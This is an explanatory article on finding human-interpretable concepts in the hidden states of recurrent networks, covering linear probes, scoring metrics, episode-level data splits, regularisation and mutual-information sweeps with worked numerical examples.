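# Finding human-interpretable concepts in the hidden states of recurrent networks: linear probes, mutual information and concept coverage

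## What does it mean to find a concept in a recurrent network?

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one element at a time and carries a vector of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. Engineers have used such networks to translate sentences, transcribe speech and play video games. In a plain recurrent network, anything retained from earlier steps has to fit into the hidden state, so that is the natural place to look for what the network keeps track of. A network that plays a team game may well register that a teammate is carrying the flag, but the entries in the vector have no labels to show this. Researchers therefore list properties that a person would recognise and test how well the hidden state predicts each one. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) calls this approach concept-based interpretability, as opposed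 to reverse engineering, which first takes the network apart and then works out what the parts do.

### How the state moves from step to step

The simplest recurrent network repeats one small calculation. At step $t$ it takes the new input $x_t$ (a character, say, or an image of the screen) and its own previous state $h_{t-1}$, multiplies each by a matrix of learned weights, adds the results and squashes every entry into the range from −1 to 1:

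$$h_t = \tanh(W_x x_t + W_h h_{t-1} + b)$$

The weights stay the same at every step. Since $h_1$ depends on $x_1$, and $h_2$ depends on $x_2$ and $h_1$, each state is a function of all the inputs so far. Many networks stack several such layers, with each layer's state serving as input to the next. The top layer's state produces the output, such as a guess at the next character or a move in a game. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, lay out the network as a grid, with time along one axis and depth along the other.

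Networks of this simple kind are hard to train. Training sends an error signal backwards through the steps, and over a long sequence the signal tends to vanish or explode. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber designed the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, in 1997 to deal with the vanishing. It has a second vector, the cell state $c$, beside the output state $h$. In the notation of PyTorch's *LSTM*, the documentation page of a widely used programming library, the cell state changes first:

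$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t$$

The layer then works out its output state from the new cell state:

$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The sign $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. The vectors $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ are gates, with entries between 0 and 1. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old cell state survives, the input gate $i_t$ sets how much new content enters, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the cell shows in $h_t$. The new content itself is $g_t$, with entries between −1 and 1. The network calculates all four from $x_t$ and $h_{t-1}$, with separate weights for each. (The 1997 design had no forget gate. According to the tutorial *Recurrent Neural Networks and Long Short-Term Memory Networks* (2023), that came in 2000.)

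A single entry of $c$ can mark whether the text is inside a pair of brackets. At an opening bracket, the forget gate is near 0, the input gate near 1 and the new content near 1, so the entry becomes about 1. At each ordinary letter, the forget gate is near 1 and the input gate near 0, so the entry keeps its value until the bracket closes. At the closing bracket, both gates go to 0, and so does the entry. Karpathy and colleagues found entries like this, which they call cells, in LSTMs trained on the Linux source code and on *War and Peace*. Some cells switch on inside quotation marks, others switch on inside the brackets after an "if", and one counts down the length of a line. The quotation cell held its value over about 230 characters, although training propagated gradients back through at most 100.

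### Where to look

If the output gate is shut in the bracket example, $h$ is 0 while $c$ is 1, and a researcher who reads only $h$ would wrongly conclude that the network has lost track of the bracket. To say where a concept is, we therefore need to specify a layer, a kind of state ($h$ or $c$), and a time step or range of steps. We call this combination a *site*. Each site contains individual entries, or units. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) makes a similar distinction, dividing its survey of the field into methods that explain single neurons and methods that explain whole layers.

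Only the hidden state $h$ passes up to the next layer and into the gates at the next step, while the cell state $c$ stays inside its own layer and is carried from step to step. Roughly, $h$ is what the rest of the network can use now, and $c$ is what the layer keeps for later. *LSTMVis* (2016), which introduced a tool for inspecting hidden states, found cell states easier to work with, but they are less convenient to extract. PyTorch's standard LSTM layer returns the top layer's $h$ for every step but $c$ only for the last one, so getting $c$ at every step requires feeding in the sequence one step at a time.

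Some architectures add their own coordinates for locating a concept, such as the layer, the board square or the update rate. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The network has three LSTM layers and updates each of them three times per move. Each layer's cell state is an 8-by-8 grid that matches the board, with 32 numbers per square, or 2,048 in total, so researchers can probe for a concept square by square. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) studies a network that plays Capture the Flag with two LSTMs, one updating at every step and the other only once every several steps. The paper looks for concepts in the two states together,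 so we can't tell from these results alone which LSTM represents a concept.

### What counts as a concept

In these tests, a concept is a function that assigns a label, either a class or a number, to the situation at each step. Bush and colleagues give the example of "the number of empty targets", which maps every Sokoban board to one, two, three or four.

A concept can also refer to the past or the future. Jaderberg and colleagues wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about Capture the Flag and asked them about the distant past, the recent past, the present and the future, which gave 200 concepts in all. The game engine can answer "Do I have the flag?" from the current frame, but it needs a record of earlier steps to answer "Did I see my teammate recently?" The researchers can label "Will I be in the opponent's base soon?" only after the game has run further. This is also true of the main concept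 in the Sokoban study, which gives for every square the direction in which the player will next push a box off it, or "never". Labels about the future depend on how the player behaves, so a different player on the same board would produce different labels.

Whoever writes the function has to decide things that ordinary language leaves open, such as how many seconds "recently" covers and whether a teammate glimpsed at the edge of the screen counts as seen. Sharkey and colleagues point out that the method can only find concepts that somebody thought of beforehand and defined well enough to label data with. If a network sorts its situations by some property that has no human name, testing for a list of human concepts won't find it.

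### Probes, sweeps and coverage

Researchers usually test for a concept with a probe, a small classifier or regression trained to predict the concept from the activations $h$ at one site while the network stays frozen. A linear probe calculates $\hat{y} = g(W h + b)$, where $W$ and $b$ are the only learned parameters and $g$ turns the result into a class or a probability. For a yes-or-no concept, the probe compares a weighted sum of the activations with a cut-off. In the Sokoban study, a probe for one square has 160 weights, one for each pairing of 32 activations with 5 classes. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the method to work on word vectors in 2015. As early as 2016, Shi, Padhi and Knight applied the method to a recurrent network, predicting grammatical properties from the hidden states of a translation system.

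A concept sweep repeats the test for every concept on a list at every chosen site, producing a grid of scores. For 200 concepts and a three-layer LSTM read at $h$ and $c$, this takes 1,200 probes, even without varying the time step. Jaderberg and colleagues trained a probe for each of their 200 concepts on 4.5 million game situations, and repeated this at several points during the network's training. A sweep can also use mutual information instead of probes, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, on average. The tool described in *ConceptTracer* (2026) takes a table of activations, with one column per unit, and a table of labels, with one column per concept, and computes the mutual information between each unit and each concept.

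Concept coverage summarizes the grid as the share of listed concepts that the network captures. If a concept counts as captured when its score reaches a set threshold at one or more sites, and 120 out of 200 concepts meet that condition, coverage is 60%. Raising the threshold or adding fifty obscure concepts to the list will probably lower the figure, even though the network is the same. Jaderberg and colleagues credit their network with knowledge of a concept when a probe can decode it "with sufficient accuracy", and a coverage score requires a specific number for that threshold.

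### Four ways to score a probe

The choice of score matters because many interesting concepts are rarely true. If a concept holds in 50 out of 1,000 steps, a probe that always answers "no" is right 95% of the time. A probe that identifies 40 of the 50 true cases but raises 60 false alarms is right only 93% of the time, even though its answers clearly carry information about the concept.

| Score | Always "no" | 40 hits, 60 false alarms |
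|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 93% |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Macro F1 | 0.49 | 0.75 |

*Accuracy* is the share of correct answers. *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a random step where the concept is true than to a random step where it is false. Ties count half, so a probe that always gives the same score gets 0.5. *F1* for a given class is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the probe's picks that are right) and recall (the share of the real cases that it picks). *Macro F1* is the unweighted average of F1 over the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. For numerical concepts, the usual score is *R-squared*, which is one minus the ratio of the probe's squared error to the squared error of always guessing the average. Perfect prediction gives 1, guessing the average gives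 0, and a probe that does worse than the average on new data scores below 0.

Bush and colleagues chose macro F1 because on most boards the player never touches most squares again, which makes "never" a safe guess. Jaderberg and colleagues report AUROC for their probes, but for single neurons they used an accuracy threshold of 97%. That threshold is only informative for fairly common concepts, because if a condition holds in fewer than 3% of steps, a neuron that carries no information about it passes. AUROC can also be misleading. The second probe in the table has an AUROC of 0.87, but 60 of its 100 alarms are false.

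### Four claims that are easy to run together

When a probe scores well, saying that the network "knows" the concept can mean four different things: that the information is in the state, that it is linearly readable there, that training put it there, or that the network uses it. Each of the last three claims implies the first, but none of the others follows from another, and the four need different tests.

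The weakest claim is that the hidden state contains information about the concept. A deterministic network's state is a function of its inputs, so it cannot contain information that the inputs lacked. *Before the Choice* (2026) makes this point about language models, and it applies equally to an LSTM. Even a concept about the future can be in the state only in the sense that something in the past predicts it. Mutual information estimates and powerful non-linear probes can help measure how much of the input's information has survived to step $t$. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) sets out the case for using the most expressive probe available, which is that a weak one underestimates the information. For the same reason, a low score does not show that the concept is absent, though some early probing papers quoted by Belinkov inferred absence from low scores.

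A linear probe tests whether a concept is linearly readable. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue that this claim is not well defined until one specifies the model, the location in it, the concept and the data. Their definition also requires a measure of error and a tolerance, and it counts the concept as linearly represented if some weights $W$ and bias $b$ keep the average error within that tolerance. A concept can easily be present without being linearly readable. Suppose two units take the values 1 and −1 independently and equally often, and the concept is true whenever they differ. The two units completely determine the label, but no weighted sum of them separates the true cases from the false ones.

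Showing that training produced a concept requires a comparison. One option is to run the same kind of probe on an untrained network, and Belinkov reports several studies in which probes decoded a good deal from random features. Another is to probe the raw input. In Capture the Flag, the screen displays the player's flag status, so a high score for "Do I have the flag?" might reflect little more than a copied pixel pattern. Bush and colleagues also probed the raw Sokoban board, and their probes on the cell state did far better. This comparison is fair because the board shows the full state of the game. Raw input would be a much weaker baseline for a concept about the past in a game where the current frame leaves most things out, because even an untrained recurrent network can retain information from earlier frames. Jaderberg and colleagues compared two trained networks. For the situation in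 which both flags lie dropped away from their bases, probes reached an AUROC of 91% on the full system and 70% on a self-play baseline. The baseline appears to be the one trained only on wins and losses, which they report did not learn the game. If so, a fair part of the 91% has little to do with skill at playing. A good score can also arise because the probe itself learned the concept, and control tasks check for this by giving the probe random but consistent labels.

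A probe score, however high, cannot show whether the network uses the concept. The probe and the network's output are computed separately from the same state, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that a state can hold leftovers from earlier processing that nothing downstream uses. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy showed something close to this by experiment. They trained models on data in which a property never varied, so that tracking it could not help with the task, and found that probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' states. Researchers can test for use by deliberately changing the hidden state and observing how the network behaves. One kind of intervention removes the information that the probe found. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites removal experiments by Elazar and colleagues in which a property's probe score need not match its importance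 to the task. Another kind replaces the information with a different value. Bush and colleagues steered the Sokoban player this way, by altering the plan that their probes had read from the cell state. Sharkey and colleagues recommend using probes only to generate hypotheses about which parts of a network matter, and confirming those hypotheses with experiments like these.

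## How is a linear probe trained on hidden states?

To train a linear probe, a researcher runs the trained network on many sequences and builds a table with one row per time step. Each row contains the activations at one site in the network and the concept's label at that step. The researcher sets some rows aside, fits a logistic or linear regression to the rest, and checks how well it predicts the labels in the rows set aside. The regression is standard, but building and dividing the table is harder because rows from neighbouring time steps closely resemble each other.

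### Probing layer by layer

The idea of probing every layer of a network comes from work on image classifiers. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted a separate linear classifier to each layer and compared these classifiers to thermometers that take the temperature in many places at once. Each probe ends in a softmax function, which turns one score per class into probabilities that add up to 1. The fitting problem is convex, so the software can't get stuck at a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall.

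In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, the probe's error was 99% on the raw pixels, 94% after the first of 16 blocks of layers, 57% after the twelfth and 31% after the last. The error falls because the later layers arrange the information in a form that a linear classifier can use more easily. They can't add information about the photograph, since each layer works only with the previous layer's output. (In a recurrent network, information about a concept can also grow over time, because new input arrives at every step.) Training pushes the last layers towards this arrangement because the network itself ends in a linear classifier. Some of the improvement doesn't require training the network. In a small digit-recognition network with random weights, the error still fell from 8% to 2% across the layers.

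### Running the network and recording its states

The researcher feeds sequences to the frozen network and saves the activations at every step. When the network plays a game, its moves help determine which situations appear in the data. Bush and colleagues fitted their Sokoban probes to 106,600 steps of the finished agent's play and tested them on 25,700 more, from 1,000 episodes on validation levels. To probe earlier versions of the agent, they collected new data from each version, because the labels depend on how it plays. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026), which probes networks that learn to predict how an environment changes, uses episodes recorded from both a random player and an expert.

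A probe trained on one kind of data may do badly on another. Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, first took their concept examples from an existing image collection. They found that the resulting probes did not generalise well to the photographs their network normally handled, so they built new sets of examples.

Researchers often store the inputs and recover the hidden states later by running the network again. With a recurrent network, they must run each episode from the beginning. If they cut a long episode into pieces and reset the state to zero at the start of each piece, they record states that the network never had during play. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026), which probes a language-model agent for signs of whether it will succeed, similarly replays each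 partial run in full from the exact stored tokens, after checking that the model has loaded correctly.

Even a correct recording begins with some unusual states. An LSTM normally starts with its cell state at zero, and the cells need time to reach their usual range. Suppose the forget gate of one cell stays at 0.9 and each step adds 0.1. The cell's value after $t$ steps is then

$$c_t = 1 - 0.9^t$$

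which is 0.65 after 10 steps, 0.88 after 20 and 0.99 after 50. A probe that answers "yes" above 0.8 would give the wrong answer for the first 15 steps, although the input has been the same throughout. Researchers can drop a stated number of opening steps or score them separately. *Multiway Multislice PHATE* (2024) goes further and fits a new logistic probe at each of many positions in the sequence and at many points in training. In one of its experiments, test accuracy at the early steps got worse as training went on, while the later steps stayed more readable. A single average over all steps would have blurred the two together.

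### Attaching a label to each step

For a concept about the present, the researcher pairs each state $h_t$ with the label from step $t$. For a concept about the past or future, the researcher chooses an offset $k$ and pairs $h_t$ with the label from step $t+k$. With $k=-10$, the probe tests whether the state retains what was true ten steps earlier, and with $k=10$, whether it predicts what will be true ten steps later. A word like "soon" needs a range, such as "at any of the next ten steps". If a study doesn't report these numbers, others can't repeat the test, and two studies that use the same name for a concept may have measured different things.

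Slightly misaligning the labels with the hidden states can change what the probe is trained to predict. The state $h_t$ already includes the input $x_t$, but the network has not yet made the move it chooses at step $t$. If the label describes the board after that move, the probe has to predict something about the future, even though the state and the label have the same row number.

A label that describes the game ten steps ahead exists only for the first 90 steps of a 100-step episode. If a researcher labels the last ten steps "no", the probe can raise its score by detecting that the game is nearly over.

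Some labels are not worth probing on a given dataset. *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (2025), which studies a model that controls a robot arm, drops every label that rarely changes, because a probe that always gave the same answer would score well on it.

### Holding out whole episodes

Researchers usually divide a table by drawing rows at random, but with sequences this can give a probe a high score even when the label is unpredictable. Suppose a researcher flips a coin for each of 100 episodes and labels every step in the episode with the result, which no network can predict. If the researcher then draws 80% of the steps at random for training, nearly every test step has a neighbouring step in the training set. The hidden states usually retain details specific to their episode, such as the colours of the map, so a probe with several hundred weights can learn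 which episodes landed heads. It may then score close to 100% on the test steps. It would score about 50% if the researcher kept all the steps of each episode together in either the training set or the test set.

The remedy is to put each episode entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set, as both the robot-arm study and *Understanding the limits of latent world models* do. The effect of this depends on the data. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) compares three ways of splitting the data. Its language models read long sequences from random processes with an unseen state, and its linear probes predict the probabilities an ideal observer would give each possible unseen state. Across 240 combinations of model and process, the median R-squared at the best layer was 0.986 when training and test positions were mixed at random, 0.970 when they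 came from separate stretches of one sequence, and 0.976 when they came from different sequences.

That gap is small, but the models did track the concept in this case, so leakage could add little to the score. Even so, the random split hid a steady decline in the score for one family of processes as the researchers increased a parameter. The decline appeared only under the two stricter splits.

Splitting the data by episode is sometimes not enough. If an agent attempts each task several times, a probe could recognise the task and predict success from how hard it is. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* therefore keeps all attempts at one task on the same side of the split. The same reasoning applies to repeated Sokoban levels or repeated sentences. For a concept that never changes within an episode, a hundred episodes of 1,000 steps give only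 100 independent examples, even though they contain 100,000 rows.

The test set also must not be used to choose the site. In *Concept Probing*, de Sousa Ribeiro, Leote and Leite (2025) stress that a probe's performance depends heavily on which layer it reads, and they propose a way to find the right layer automatically. If a researcher tries 30 sites and reports the best test score, that score will partly reflect luck. It is safer to fit the probes on the training episodes, choose the site on the validation episodes, and report the score on the test episodes.

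### Fitting the probe

For a yes-or-no concept, the probe's weighted sum of the activations, plus the bias, is called the logit. The logistic function $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$ turns the logit into a probability. Take a site with only two units, where the activations are $h = (0.8, -0.3)$, the weights are $w = (2, -1)$ and the bias is $b = -0.5$:

$$w \cdot h + b = 2(0.8) + (-1)(-0.3) - 0.5 = 1.4, \qquad \sigma(1.4) \approx 0.80$$

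The probe assigns the concept an 80% chance of being true at this step. Its loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the correct answer, which is 0.22 if the concept is true and 1.62 if it is false. Fitting adjusts the weights and bias to reduce the average loss. If the concept is true here, one step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 changes the weights to about (2.16, −1.06) and the bias to −0.30, which raises the probability for the same state to 0.85. In practice, each adjustment uses many rows.

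With many units and few rows, a probe can fit the training labels perfectly without learning anything general. A linear classifier with 512 inputs can reproduce any labelling of 513 points, even a random one, unless the points happen to line up in an unusual way. Researchers therefore usually add a penalty on large weights, which is called regularisation. With $p_t$ for the probe's probability and $y_t$ for the label (1 or 0), the software looks for the $w$ and $b$ that minimise

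$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t}\bigl[-y_t \log p_t - (1-y_t)\log(1-p_t)\bigr] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

A larger $\lambda$ keeps the weights smaller. The researcher tries several values and picks one using validation data, again split by episode. The researcher can also reduce the number of inputs. Alain and Bengio kept a fixed random subset of the activations in an image network whose first layers have a few million each. The 2023 survey by Lee and colleagues describes elastic-net regularisation, which penalises both the squares and the absolute sizes of the weights. Researchers use it to identify the individual neurons that matter for a concept.

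For a concept that is a number, ridge regression adds the same penalty on the weights to ordinary least squares. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) uses it to probe an LSTM that steers a simulated drone. The researchers fit a separate probe for each of many quantities, including the drone's own motion, the distance to other aircraft, and past and future states of the surroundings. They train the probes on states from 250 random seeds and test them on states from 250 others. They rescale each quantity to a common spread and score its probe as one minus the mean squared error, which equals R-squared if the quantity has a variance of 1 in the test data.

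The researchers examine what information the LSTM retains after something else temporarily takes over the controls. If a probe fitted to uninterrupted flights does worse on interrupted ones, the LSTM may have lost the information, or its hidden states may have shifted so that the probe's weights no longer suit them. To tell these apart, the researchers also fit a new probe to the interrupted flights. If it does well, the information is still there.

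Simple checks can catch errors in the code before anyone interprets a score. A probe should do very well when its input contains the answer, and no better than chance when the input is random noise or the labels have been shuffled. These checks only test the code, so control tasks are still needed to test the probe.

### How much labelled data a probe needs

de Sousa Ribeiro, Leote and Leite (2025), in *On the Performance of Concept Probing*, measured how a probe's training data affect its accuracy. They trained five kinds of probe, two of them linear, on eight image classifiers. None of the networks was recurrent. For concepts that matter to the network's task, such as a yellow belly for a network that identifies birds, accuracy began to level off at about 200 training examples. With 250 examples, the probes reached on average 97.3% of the highest accuracy measured. Concepts that don't matter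 to the task needed more examples and still scored much lower.

These numbers are far below the 4.5 million situations that Jaderberg and colleagues used for Capture the Flag, but they don't apply directly to hidden states. The 250 images are separate pictures, whereas a concept may change only once in 250 consecutive steps. The study also used equal numbers of true and false examples, 125 of each. If a concept is true in 5% of steps, a researcher needs about 2,500 well-separated steps to find 125 true cases.

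Balancing the data this way also changes what the probe's probabilities mean. Suppose the two-unit probe above was trained on a balanced set. In ordinary play, where the concept holds in 5% of steps, the odds of a true case are 19 times lower, so the probability for the same state drops from 0.80 to about 0.18. The ranking of the steps stays the same, so AUROC is unaffected, but applying a 50% cut-off to the probe's original probabilities would produce many false positives.

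Random labeling errors reduce accuracy only moderately until they become common. When de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues flipped 20% of the training labels at random, accuracy fell by 9.3% relative to clean labels, and it fell much faster once more than 30% were flipped. Real mistakes did more damage. In a widely used set of bird photographs, they found that 18.2% of the labels for their chosen concepts were wrong, and training on these labels lowered accuracy by 13.1%. Of the wrong labels, 93.4% marked a feature as present when it was absent.

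Timing errors in a sequence are similarly lopsided. If a concept holds for ten steps at a time and its labels arrive two steps late, the labels miss the first two steps of every occurrence and wrongly mark the two steps after it ends. We can't infer from results on photographs how much this would harm a probe on an LSTM, but treating such errors as random noise would be optimistic.

The same study found that probes were not significantly worse when fitted to images the network had already seen in training, though the researchers could test this only for the traffic-sign and toy-train networks. Reusing training images helps when labelled data are scarce.

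A probe's weights can keep changing after its score has levelled off. In *Probing the Probes* (2025), which also studies image networks, ordinary classifier probes for "dog" shifted towards telltale details such as eyes and snouts as the training set grew from 10 to 1,000 images. The weights reflect what best separates the true examples from the false ones in a particular data set, which may be only part of the concept.

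### Using probes to compare strategies

Probes can also test a hypothesis about how a network solves its task, if the hypothesis implies what the network should track at each step. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers'*, did this for arithmetic using gated recurrent units, or GRUs, which are simpler relatives of the LSTM with gates but no separate cell state. They trained 20 GRU networks, each with 15 hidden units, and examined the best one. Each network read a fully bracketed expression such as ( 5 − ( 2 − 3 ) ) one symbol at a time and gave the answer at the end. The training set had 3,000 expressions for each of five lengths, ranging from one number to seven, and the test expressions had up to nine.

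There are at least two ways to work out an expression such as 5 − (2 − 3) from left to right. One is to keep a running total and remember whether to add or subtract the next number. The total is 5 after the 5, 3 after the 2, and 6 after the 3, which is added because the minus sign before the bracket reverses the one inside. The other is to work recursively, setting the 5 aside at the inner bracket, working out 2 − 3 = −1, and subtracting that from the 5 when the bracket closes.

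| Symbol just read | ( | 5 | − | ( | 2 | − | 3 | ) | ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running total | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Recursive result | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | −1 | 6 | 6 |
| Mode for the running total | + | + | − | − | − | + | + | − | + |

Both strategies end at 6, so we can't tell them apart from the network's answer, but their values differ at four of the nine steps. Hupkes and colleagues calculated the values that each strategy requires at every step of many expressions, and trained linear probes, which they called diagnostic classifiers, to predict those values from the 15 activations. They had first tried plotting the units one by one. A few units seemed to follow the mode, but the plots didn't measure how closely, and wouldn't show anything spread over several units.

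They chose linear probes so that the probe would read out a value the network had already computed, not compute it itself. This suits the GRU's hidden state, because the network's output layer also reads it linearly. They pointed out that a gate, in contrast, affects the output only after a multiplication and a non-linear function. A probe on the gates might therefore need to be non-linear, and it could then compute features that the network never uses.

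On 5,000 expressions of nine numbers each, the probe's predictions correlated far more strongly with the running total (0.95) than with the recursive result (0.52). Even the 0.52 doesn't necessarily mean that the network does some recursive work, since the two sequences agree at many steps. The probe for the mode was right at least 98% of the time on expressions of up to five numbers and 93% on expressions of nine. Hupkes and colleagues concluded that the network roughly follows the running-total strategy and probably doesn't keep a stack of intermediate results. The second conclusion is weaker, because a linear probe would also score low if the stack were stored in a non-linear form.

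The match is imperfect. The probe's predictions drift a little at every symbol, whereas a true running total stays fixed while the network reads brackets and operators. Hupkes and colleagues suggested that the network takes in each number more gradually than the running-total strategy does. The probes also did poorly on expressions whose brackets all open to the right, like the one in the table. These should be easy for the running-total strategy, because no numbers follow a closing bracket, so there is no earlier mode to restore. The network also makes larger errors on such expressions when they are long, but the study does not establish why.

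## What does mutual information measure that a probe does not?

A linear probe can detect a concept only if a weighted sum of the activations goes up or down with it. Suppose a unit tracks which lane a game character is in, with −1 for left, 0 for middle and 1 for right, and the character spends half its time in the middle and a quarter in each outer lane. The unit's value is enough to determine whether the character is in the middle lane. But a logistic probe that reads only this unit can't detect this, because the "yes" value is between two "no" values and the fitted weight ends up at zero. Mutual information can capture a relationship of any shape, so this unit gets the highest possible score. However, mutual information is harder to estimate than a probe's accuracy, and a high value doesn't mean that the rest of the network could easily use the information.

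### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures how uncertain we are about a concept before we look at the network. For a concept $C$ that takes the value $c$ with probability $p(c)$, it is

$$H(C) = -\sum_c p(c)\log_2 p(c)$$

A yes-or-no concept that is true half the time has an entropy of 1 bit, like a fair coin. One that is true in 5% of steps has an entropy of only 0.29 bits, because "no" is nearly always the right answer. Mutual information is the amount by which this uncertainty shrinks, on average, once we know the activation $U$ of a unit:

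$$I(U;C) = H(C) - H(C\mid U) = \sum_{u,c} p(u,c)\log_2\frac{p(u,c)}{p(u)\,p(c)}$$

The term $H(C\mid U)$ is the uncertainty about the concept that remains once the unit's value is known, and $p(u,c)$ is how often the two values occur together. If the unit and the concept are independent, $p(u,c)$ equals $p(u)\,p(c)$, so every logarithm is zero and the mutual information is zero.

Take 100 steps in which a unit is either on or off:

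| | Concept true | Concept false |
|---|---|---|
| Unit on | 40 | 10 |
| Unit off | 10 | 40 |

The concept is true in 50 of the 100 steps, so its entropy is 1 bit. It is true 80% of the time when the unit is on and 20% of the time when the unit is off. In both cases 0.72 bits of uncertainty remain, so the mutual information is 0.28 bits. Guessing the concept from this unit would be right 80% of the time, but the unit removes only 28% of the uncertainty. The mutual information would be the same if the 80% and 20% were swapped.

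Mutual information can't exceed the concept's entropy, so raw bits are a poor way to compare concepts. A unit that perfectly tracks a concept true in 5% of steps scores 0.29 bits, about the same as the unreliable unit in the table. Dividing by the concept's entropy gives 1 for the perfect unit and 0.28 for the unreliable one.

### Scoring every unit against every concept

A concept sweep with mutual information has five steps:

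1. Run the frozen network and save a column of activations for each unit and a column of labels for each concept.
2. Sort each unit's activations into bins, or choose an estimator that works on the activations directly.
3. Compute the mutual information for every pair of unit and concept.
4. Shuffle the labels and compute all the scores again, many times over, to see what chance produces.
5. Keep the pairs whose real scores beat the shuffled ones by a margin that allows for the number of pairs.

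With bins, the probabilities in the formula are counts divided by the number of steps, as in the table. Bins of equal width can work badly for an LSTM's cell state, which has no fixed upper limit, because a few large values stretch the range and crowd most steps into one or two bins. Bins that hold equal numbers of steps avoid this. Estimates generally rise as the bins become finer, as *On the Theory and Algorithm for rigorous discretization* (2014) shows, so scores from 10 bins are not comparable with scores from 30.

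A nearest-neighbour estimator does not need bins. For each step, it finds the distance to, say, the third-closest activation among steps with the same label, then counts all steps within that distance, whatever their label. The labels of the counted steps occur in their usual proportions if the unit carries no information about the concept, while nearly all of them match the original step's label if the unit tracks the concept closely.

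A layer of 512 units and a list of 200 concepts give 102,400 pairs to test. If every unit were pure noise, a test at the 5% level would still flag about 5,120 pairs. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which requires a p-value below about 0.0000005. Getting a p-value that small by shuffling takes about two million shuffles, whereas a thousand are enough for a max-statistic correction. After each shuffle, the researcher records only the highest score among all 102,400 pairs, and a score from the unshuffled data has to beat 95% of these maxima.

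### Information that comes from chance

Even if a unit and a concept are independent, a finite sample will show some association between them. True mutual information can't be negative, so chance pushes the estimate up from zero. *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (2026) derives the size of this bias for binned data. With $r$ bins, $s$ classes and $n$ independent samples, it is approximately

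$$\frac{(r-1)(s-1)}{2n}$$

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. One nat is 1.44 bits. The formula comes from the entropies. A finite sample underestimates all of them, but it underestimates the entropy of the unit and concept together by the most, because that distribution has the most cells. Mutual information subtracts this joint entropy from the sum of the two separate ones, so the errors combine into an overestimate.

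With 30 bins, a yes-or-no concept and 1,000 samples, the bias is 29/2,000 = 0.0145 nats, or about 0.02 bits. Researchers can correct the estimate by subtracting either this amount or the average score obtained with the shuffled labels. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses a similar correction and reports that the error is very small in its experiments, where samples far outnumber the possible values.

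Hidden states from neighbouring steps are not independent, so a thousand of them provide less information than a thousand independent samples. If they are equivalent to only 200 independent samples, the formula gives a bias of about 0.1 bits.

### Shuffling labels in sequences

The same dependence can invalidate the permutation test. Suppose 1,000 steps come from ten episodes of 100 steps each. A concept such as "my team plays in red" is true throughout five of the episodes, and a unit stays on throughout five episodes and off throughout the rest. If the two are unrelated, the unit's five episodes are equally likely to be any of 252 combinations, and 52 of these give mutual information of at least 0.28 bits. The result for the unit in the table above could therefore be a coincidence that occurs 21% of the time.

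Shuffling the 1,000 labels one by one would hide this because it breaks up the long runs. The shuffled scores then average about 0.0007 bits, which makes 0.28 bits look overwhelming. A permutation test requires that the samples could have come in any order, which is not true of steps in an episode.

One remedy is to shuffle whole episodes, pairing the activations from one with the complete label sequence from another. In the example, this gives the correct 21%. Another remedy is to rotate the labels within each episode by a random number of steps. This keeps runs mostly intact, but it leaves the labels unchanged for a concept that never changes during an episode. Suppose a unit counts steps and a concept is usually true late in the game. Swapping episodes of equal length preserves that association in the shuffled data, so the test won't flag the pair for that reason alone. Rotation destroys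 the association, so the test may flag the pair.

Ten episodes are also far too few for a sweep. Even a perfect match has a p-value of 2 in 252, or 0.8%, because a perfect mismatch scores just as high. That is too large to be significant after correcting for 102,400 tests, however many steps each episode contains.

### Saliency and selectivity

A unit that responds to a concept may respond to fifty others as well. *ConceptTracer* therefore gives each pair two scores. Saliency is the mutual information between the unit and the concept, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Selectivity is the share of the unit's total saliency that belongs to the concept:

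$$\text{selectivity}(i,j) = \frac{\hat I(i,j)}{\sum_k \hat I(i,k)}$$

The sum runs over every concept on the list. The tool tests both scores with shuffled labels and a max-statistic correction. It applies the same shuffle to every concept, which keeps the relations between them intact.

The researchers tried this on TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions from tables, so the results are not direct evidence about recurrent networks. The table contained visits to a hospital emergency department, and the concepts were 660 diagnostic codes at three levels of detail. TabPFN has 24 layers with 192 units each, so there were about three million unit-concept pairs. Fewer than 1% of the units were significantly salient and selective for any concept. The highest-scoring pairs came from early, middle and late layers.

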